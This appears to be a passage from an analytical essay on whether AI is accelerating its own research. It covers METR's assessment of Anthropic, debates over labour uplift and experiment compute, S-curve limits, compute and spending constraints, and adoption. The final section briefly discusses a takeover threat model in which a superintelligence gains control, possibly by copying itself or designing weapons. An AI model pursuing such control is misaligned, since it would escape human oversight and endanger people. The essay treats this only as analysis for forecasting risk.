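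Training time could also delay the loop, because leading models take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, the total training time never exceeds 20 months, however many runs there are. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the results hardly changed.

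Better records could settle some of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how they divide their compute between uses. If AI researchers can replace experiments, a company has a reason to move chips from experiments to running more AI researchers as they become cheaper to run. A move towards experiments would instead suggest that experiments are the bottleneck.

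### Automating the rest of the economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett consider a software-only explosion unlikely and expect AI to change the world mainly by doing ordinary work. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that research and development produced only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, while investment in equipment and other capital produced about half. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. These figures are good evidence about where AI will create the most economic value, but much weaker evidence about whether the software loop can accelerate, because a company could run that loop even if research were a small part of the economy.

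Their evidence on the loop itself is that, of the fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, which suggests that software progress depends on experiment compute. They also point out that better programming tools have automated parts of research for decades without causing an explosion. But people still did the rest of the work, and the loop closes only when AI can do nearly all of it. METR's more recent finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic also weakens this point.

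Erdil and Barnett also argue that research jobs need such a wide range of skills that AI will automate many ordinary jobs first. By their count, only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 main tasks can be done with abstract reasoning alone. This argument is more convincing for laboratory science than for AI research, where the experiments run on computers.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, the premise of a fast, software-only takeoff is false, but AI could still become far more capable than people. They expect AI to outperform people at nearly all economically valuable work eventually, and think broad automation could make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does today. AI would then help build the chips and power stations that software improvements alone can't provide. This would take longer and be much easier to notice, because many people would lose their jobs before AI reached its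 most dangerous level. Voters and governments would then have a reason to intervene and some time to do it.

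## Checking whether AI already speeds up AI research

If the software feedback loop has begun, AI capabilities should be improving faster than they used to, and faster than growth in computing power can explain. Outsiders can hardly test this, because companies keep secret both their newest models and the records of how they made them. In 2026 Anthropic let METR see some of those records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far on whether the loop has begun, though readers can see only part of the evidence behind it.

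### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

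The main figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could first use them. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and including them raises the estimated speedup to 1.9 from an earlier figure of about 1.7.

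The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The wider range is the better guide to what the index shows, and its lower end would mean almost no acceleration.

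With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Underestimating the earlier rate would exaggerate the speed-up. Suppose the index appeared to rise by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards. If the true earlier rate was 12.5 points, the acceleration is 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold.

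Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They based this partly on evidence that METR could not publish.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. METR guesses that by October 2026 AI was causing about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and the causes simply add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

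So far, AI speeds up AI research mostly by helping people. One employee told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs of such contributions. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

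### What an outsider can check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to protect information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate training measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that detailed estimates of AI's own contribution were also removed, and that Anthropic refused some requests for data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

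Outsiders can partly check the 1.9 measurement. They can look at the index scores in METR's chart, examine how much the slope depends on a few models, and compare the released models with Epoch's independent index, but they can't check the scores of the unreleased models. Nor can they work out how METR arrived at 80 per cent, so for that figure they have to rely on the testimony of people who saw the evidence. Publishing everything might not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

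METR's record gives some reason to trust its testimony. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. It objected that a staff survey had a small sample and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also disclosed that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But METR's independence has limits. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

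The redactions also hid how close Anthropic thought it was to a threshold in its own safety rules. The company crosses the threshold for dramatic acceleration when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

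### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, published an interpretation of it the next day. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Each step of the inference needs an assumption:

1. **Overall progress is twice as fast.** This treats the index as a measure of effective compute, so that each point takes the same proportional increase at any level.
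2. **Algorithms improve two to three times faster.** Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If algorithms used to supply a share s of progress, doubling the total means speeding them up by a factor of 1 + 1/s. That is 2.5 if s is two-thirds and 3 if s is a half. Cotra widens the range to 2 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.
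3. **Researchers work four to nine times faster.** Cotra's equal weighting of labour and experiments makes the uplift the square of the speed-up in algorithms, provided that AI has not caused experiment compute to grow any faster.
4. **The uplift is now perhaps tenfold.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so holding the new pace takes a growing uplift. If the next improvement takes 1.6 times as much labour as it would have at the start, an uplift of 6.25 has to become 10. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain.

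Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with all their reading, thinking and talking sped up as well as their coding. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because a team has to divide and coordinate its work.

Squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The next table shows the results of applying Cotra's second and third steps to several of METR's figures, assuming that algorithms previously accounted for 60 per cent of progress.

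| Speed-up of the index | Needed speed-up of algorithms | Labour uplift if AI causes all of it | Labour uplift if AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.5 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 4.2 | 17 | 12 |

The 60 per cent is also uncertain, because published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is close to the average in informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff, who said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR rightly treats these polls as very loose evidence. In an experiment it ran in early 2025, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

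Cotra then argues that more capable AI should speed up researchers further, which should produce more capable AI sooner. If this acceleration compounds, an extrapolation that Cotra calls "naive" gives superintelligence within a year.

This last step needs much more evidence than the assessment provides. METR found one change of pace, and compounding would mean a series of them. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is ten years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025. If progress stays at twice that pace, it takes five years. If the pace keeps doubling every six months, it takes about 20 months. These cases are hard to tell apart with only a year of data after the change. Cotra's fourth step also weakens the extrapolation, because progress keeps accelerating as the easy improvements run out only if r in the takeoff models is above 1.

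### The contribution of experiment compute

On 28 November Karthik Tadepalli challenged the 80 per cent figure. METR had ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but not growth in experiment compute. If AI writes code for ten times as many experiments, a company will want more chips to run them.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Suppose AI multiplies the output of research labour by K. If each chip costs the same however many the company uses, the company's best response is to multiply experiment compute by K as well. Progress then becomes K times as fast (K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K), and the exponents divide the credit 55 to 45 between labour and compute. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 per cent, attributing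 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to experiment compute, with the other 20 per cent unexplained.

If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's figure for labour uplift is also too high. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times faster takes a 6.25-fold labour uplift if experiment compute does not rise in response, but only a 2.5-fold uplift if compute rises in proportion.

The weak point is that Tadepalli infers how much Anthropic spent on experiments from how much it should have spent. Extra chips may well get more expensive, or have to be taken from training and serving customers. But the price would have to climb steeply for METR's figure to hold. For AI to get 80 per cent of the credit it shares with experiment compute, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute. Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the ideal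 adjustment, measured in orders of magnitude. With a tenfold uplift, it would have doubled its experiment compute when the formula calls for ten times as much. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that a leading AI company would respond so slowly. One researcher METR interviewed said they were now limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code, which fits Tadepalli's account.

Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes training and serving customers, so it does not show whether compute for experiments jumped after October 2025. It suggests, though, that a tenfold increase in experiment compute on top of normal growth would have been very hard to achieve in a year. A 2.5-fold increase is more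 plausible, so Tadepalli's account is most plausible if the labour uplift is modest.

The two attributions measure different things. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI had made them easy to write, most of the acceleration would not have happened without AI, and METR's 80 per cent could still be right. But the software feedback loop is supposed to work on the chips a company already has. With experiment compute held fixed, a 2.5-fold uplift speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7, while a company that can buy more chips gets a factor of 2.5. Tadepalli concludes that the finding favours regulation that limits research compute.

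### Code, surveys and the share of work AI leads

Another way to estimate labour uplift is from the amount of code engineers write. Anthropic reported that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR that some colleagues disagree with, tries to correct for this. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code makes them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. This estimate barely changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code, and to about 2 if AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same function.

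Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. In Cotra's framework, that would speed up overall progress only about 1.35-fold if experiment compute does not respond and algorithms supply 60 per cent of progress. Kwa's data end in the spring and METR's in October, which could explain some of the gap, and help with work other than coding could explain some too. Kwa's figure also fits Tadepalli's account, in which extra experiments contribute to progress.

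Claims about uplift need a precise meaning to be comparable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fourfold uplift means the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, on everything from coding to meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level in the spring. METR (2026) warned in May that people struggle to answer such complex quantitative questions accurately.

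Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead estimates the share of research that AI leads, and is the source of the 26 per cent figure for August. That share has to be converted into a speedup. If the mix of work had stayed the same and AI had done its 26 per cent instantly, without helping with the rest, research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI also helps with the rest, so the speedup could be larger. But AI may lead many small projects that nobody would have bothered with before, which would raise its share without speeding up anything important. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extends the trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027, based on a measure that Claude itself supplied.

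Tests of single skills show very fast gains. In one internal Anthropic test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview increased it about 52-fold in April 2026. These results show that AI can do useful research engineering. But they are weak evidence about the overall pace of research, because researchers may still have to wait for training runs or choose between unpromising ideas.

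### Google DeepMind and the earlier acceleration

Decrypt reported in October 2026 (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*) that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

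Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to disagree. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains. The interview is more recent, but the October report is the better evidence about Google for now because it gave measurements. The report shows that a company can automate most of its coding without getting measurably faster. It is also consistent with METR's results, because if Anthropic has sped up and Google has not, an estimate that includes every developer should be lower than one for Anthropic alone.

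Progress has also accelerated before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later models' scores. Epoch's index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best predictor for these three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

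Epoch AI attributes the change to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, along with more reinforcement learning and more compute when models are run. A new training method was enough to produce a speed-up as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, so the size of an acceleration is no evidence that AI caused it. METR's attribution therefore depends on the interviews and the redacted material. The three accelerating measures also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so Epoch cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

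### Observations that would settle it

Several things that companies or evaluators could report over the next year would help to show whether the acceleration is continuing.

| What to observe | Result that would confirm continued acceleration | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | It rises faster than it did in the year to October 2026 | It keeps its present slope, or returns to the old one |
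| Other companies' indexes | They steepen as AI takes over more of the research | They stay steady while AI writes nearly all the code |
| Experiment compute | Algorithms improve faster although experiment compute grows no faster than before | Algorithms speed up only where experiment compute does |
| Labour uplift | Uplift and the pace of progress rise together | Uplift rises but progress does not |
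| Work that is hard to score | Researchers adopt research directions and test designs that AI proposes | Gains remain confined to tasks a computer can check |
| Autonomy | AI completes important parts of model training without help | People still have to steer most of the work |

An index that keeps its present slope would be good evidence that AI had made research faster once, but not evidence that the gains compound. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because benchmarks may run out of difficult tasks and Anthropic expects its measures to change if companies agree to limit the pace of development. Controlled experiments would be the best test of how much AI speeds up work, but METR could not run one because developers are now so reluctant to work without AI. Researchers can also look for a speedup in public results, without any company's cooperation. In August, according to METR's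 *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that AI had raised the rate of discovery.

The most useful figure to publish would be monthly experiment compute since early 2025. Anthropic already has the data, which would show directly whether experiment compute responded to AI as Tadepalli assumes.

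## Testing whether a growth trend will level off

An AI trend can be steep and well measured and still be about to flatten. Sceptics often object that growth which looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve, like the number of cases in an epidemic, which multiplies until few people are left to infect. The usual S-curve is the logistic curve:

dy/dt = g · y · (1 − y/K)

Here y is the growing quantity, K is its ceiling, and g is its growth rate while it is still very small. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate at any moment, g(1 − y/K). This rate has fallen by 1 per cent when y is a hundredth of K, and by only 10 per cent when y is a tenth of K. The slowdown becomes obvious around the turning point, where y is half of K and the growth rate has halved.

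Suppose leading models have a 40-hour time horizon, which doubles every four months while it is far below the ceiling. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, with different ceilings.

| Ceiling on the time horizon | How much growth has slowed so far | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23 months |
| 20,000 hours | 0.2% | 23 months |
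| 4,000 hours | 1% | 27 months |
| 2,200 hours | 2% | 36 months |
| 1,000 hours | 4% | Never |
| 400 hours | 10% | Never |

Nobody can measure growth precisely enough to tell these cases apart. A forum reanalysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, puts the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.7 to 5.1. A 10 per cent slowdown would lengthen the doubling time to 4.8 months, which is within that interval.

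Collecting more early data doesn't help much. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) finds that S-curves often fit past data impressively but predict the future poorly unless the data span the turning point. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* derives a limit for one common model of how products spread. When few people adopt a product without being influenced by others, no forecast of the final number of customers is much better than a guess until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak in new customers. If that peak comes in year nine, a useful forecast is possible in year six at the earliest.

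### What each side has to show

The S-curve objection defeats the argument only if growth levels off below the level needed for automated research. If that level is a 2,000-hour horizon, a ceiling of 20,000 hours delays reaching it by less than a month. Knowing that every exponential ends doesn't tell us where this one will. The trend data don't tell us either, because they fit a ceiling of 1,000 hours about as well as no ceiling. Both the people who raise the objection and the people who extrapolate the trend therefore need some reason besides the trend data to place the ceiling below or above the required level.

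Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that people who have no such reason should, by default, expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. Under its version of this rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. AI has been improving quickly for about seven years, since about 2019, so the chance that this rapid improvement ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent.

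The answer depends on which trend the forecaster means. The four-month doubling time dates only from about 2024, and by the same rule it has nearly an even chance of ending within two years. Doublings could then return to every seven months, which would delay the predicted outcome but wouldn't be a plateau. The rule therefore supports a short timeline based on the recent pace much less than it supports the general claim that AI will keep improving.

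The post also describes forecasters who predicted year after year that solar power would stop accelerating and were wrong each time. Such cases are a good reason not to assume that a trend will flatten just when it starts to look alarming. But they were chosen because the forecasters failed, so they don't show how often trends continue.

### Physical limits on compute

A better way to test whether growth will level off is to examine what produces it. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that various limits would allow by 2030.

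| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electric power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100s or the equivalent | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion word fragments | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
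| Minimum time for each step of the computation | Set by chip and network delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be feasible. It expected power to run short first. It estimated the power required by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 chips and 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but more efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training would together reduce the power needed per operation by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All American data centres together were using about 20 gigawatts at the time.

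Even the lowest figure in the table, 10²⁸ FLOP, is a hundred times the 10²⁶ FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, so if training runs stop growing at their present size, these physical limits won't be the reason.

The data estimate is the least certain, and its high end is more than 3,000 times its low end. It depends on how much text is good enough to use, how many times a model can usefully train on it, and how much images and video add. Model-generated data could raise it further. A more pessimistic forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that natural text will run out around the end of the decade. It also suggests that today's reasoning training may mostly draw out abilities a model already has. If that is right, the shortage of text would matter much more, because training on tasks couldn't make up for it.

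Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom alone shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to two million H100s. But this growth is slower than that of the largest data centre, which is 3.3-fold a year. If both rates continued for five years, the largest data centre would need four times its current share of the world's new chips. It can't outgrow the chip supply forever, so the growth of the largest training runs should eventually slow to roughly the rate of chip production.

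Construction time also makes growth harder to sustain. xAI built Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as more typical for a cluster of that size. Larger sites can take longer. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to take four to five years. To keep training compute growing fourfold a year, a company whose data centres take one year to build has to order one with four times its current computing power. If they take three years, it has to order 64 times its current computing power before seeing what the intermediate models can do, and few boards will approve that.

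### Money

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons for growth to slow before 2030, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. The latest company accounts make it easier to judge whether investors' mood is changing. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than a year before.

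This spending now exceeds what some of the companies earn. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) gives third-quarter figures for free cash flow, the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending. The companies calculate it in somewhat different ways.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
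| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that fears about the spending helped wipe $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies. Phillips (2026) points out in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it, although Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities.

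The accounts don't yet show a ceiling, however. If the three companies with negative cash flow had cut their spending until they broke even, the quarter's total would have been about a fifth lower, but still roughly 45 per cent higher than a year earlier. Some of the shortfall was also temporary or unrelated to AI, such as the $5.2 billion European fine Alphabet paid during the quarter. Microsoft reduced its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports that Amazon kept its plan to spend $220 billion this year after a cash outflow of $42.4 billion over twelve months.

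Spending can't grow like this for much longer, though. The industry expects spending of about $1.3 trillion next year, up about 75 per cent. At that rate, the annual total would reach nearly $7 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of the United States' present yearly output. Some slowdown before then is very likely, even if AI is profitable.

Compute would grow more slowly if spending stopped rising, but it would still grow because chips get better. If the computing power sold grows 2.5 times a year while spending grows 1.75 times, better and cheaper chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.4. With flat spending, sales of computing power would grow about 1.4 times a year, or 0.15 orders of magnitude instead of 0.4. This figure is rough, because capital spending also covers buildings, power equipment and, at Amazon, robots and satellites. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly predicts that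 training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

### Time horizons if compute slows

A bend in compute would affect capabilities more if algorithms also depend on compute. The model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which horizons grow in proportion to compute, has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. β measures how much harder algorithms become to improve as they get better, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Once growth rates are steady, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, halving its growth therefore halves the growth of both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If the model also includes human researchers,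 and their numbers keep growing, halving compute growth reduces the growth of horizons by 45 per cent instead of 50.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that forecast, models reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80 per cent success, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer at higher success thresholds because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown.

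Horizons have grown faster since then, so they may now reach lower thresholds before compute growth slows. Suppose horizons double every four months until January 2028 and every eight months afterwards. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, they reach a working year at 50 per cent success in mid-2029, about nine months later than without the slowdown. For the stricter threshold of three working years at 80 per cent success, starting from one hour in February 2026, the slowdown delays the date from spring 2030 to mid-2032. So people who expect a low threshold can accept the whole model and barely change their dates.

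The evidence for the model is limited because Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and horizons on only two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The relation was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some flattening at the top. When they allowed for that flattening, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. GPT-6 Astra has already reached a horizon of about one working week, which is strong evidence against the version with flattening. The model also leaves out the software feedback loop, which could keep progress going through a compute slowdown.

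### S-curves fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, directly to the horizons of 15 leading models, the most recent from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. They concluded that AI might plateau soon, but that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

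Their curve soon failed. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the turning point. GPT-5, released two months after the fitted turning point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so their curve's ceiling was probably below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month as the paper and had a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the lower end of its 95 per cent interval was 5.3 hours. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first in its list of mistaken S-curves.

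The curve had fitted the old data so well partly because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 30 per cent error on GPT-5 counts far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2, whose horizon is only a few seconds, so the last few models determined most of the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with METR's exponential isn't fair, because the two curves were fitted by minimising different errors, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

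They also proposed a second model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic abilities by another for reasoning. Its turning points are in November 2024 and June 2026, and its forecast stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's November estimate that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months counts against this model too. A later version of the work, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although its abstract still disclaims any rigorous forecast.

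Comparing two models is a very poor test of whether a trend is slowing. METR's figures rose from 12 hours in February to 40 in November, or one doubling every 5.2 months, which appears slower than the recent trend. But the uncertainty in the February figure alone allows anything from a doubling every three months to a decline, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

If growth passes one low predicted ceiling, that is little evidence against a higher one. In the forum reanalysis, four curves fitted METR's data about equally well. At 50 per cent success, the steady exponential reached a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) in September 2028 and an accelerating curve reached it in November 2027, while the S-curve almost never reached it. A 40-hour horizon therefore doesn't rule out that S-curve. Nguyen and Fithian criticise how METR estimates horizons but don't dispute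 that horizons have grown exponentially so far. Their statistical model doesn't use release dates, so the growth they find isn't built into it.

Any benchmark scored from 0 to 100 per cent will eventually produce an S-curve as models run out of difficult tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its task suite as nearly saturated, so if results had levelled off then, that would have been weak evidence that AI capabilities had too.

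### One S-curve after another

Many people answer the S-curve objection by saying that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limit. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of airspeed records, which support both this reply and the objection. When propellers reached their limit, jets replaced them, and the record kept rising through several generations of engine. It then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because no government or company wanted to pay for the next generation.

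Ge and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this. When several S-curves are multiplied, their product grows exponentially at first, but growth slows as each curve flattens, and it stops once they all have. Exponential growth therefore continues only if new technologies keep arriving.

The more each new technique contributes, the less often companies need one to sustain the trend. Suppose each new technique eventually multiplies time horizons tenfold. To keep horizons doubling every four months, companies need a new technique about every 13 months. If one arrives every 27 months instead, the average doubling time becomes eight months, and the forecast dates move later. Companies can also combine many small improvements, so they may not need a famous breakthrough each time.

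AI has one well-documented handover of this kind. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, as the gains from larger pretraining runs seemed to be shrinking. Epoch AI traced an acceleration to them, which is evidence that a new method can restore growth. But we can't tell from one case how often this will happen. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* treats the faster pace as possibly temporary and plots a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate makes a return that early unlikely.

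### Limits on adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI changes the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt it. This objection doesn't depend on where capabilities level off. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and users have to reorganise their work around them, which can take decades. They give the example of electricity, where factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until owners redesigned the buildings and the work. They expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

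This is a good reason to doubt that a model with a year-long horizon would transform the economy in the year it appeared. It is a much weaker objection to automated AI research, which requires adoption only inside a few AI companies. Those companies understand the technology, can test it on their own work, and already use it to write most of their code. A software feedback loop could run inside them while hospitals and factories changed very little.

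The objection becomes stronger again at the step where a superintelligence takes control. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains much of its power because people build robots and factories for it. If that takes decades, people have longer to notice what is happening. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that limiting AI systems' power to act in the world is a better defence than trying to limit their abilities. But a system that could copy itself to other computers or design weapons wouldn't have to wait for ordinary customers to adopt it. The protection from slow adoption therefore depends on whether an AI could take control without people's cooperation, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about how past technologies spread can't settle that question.

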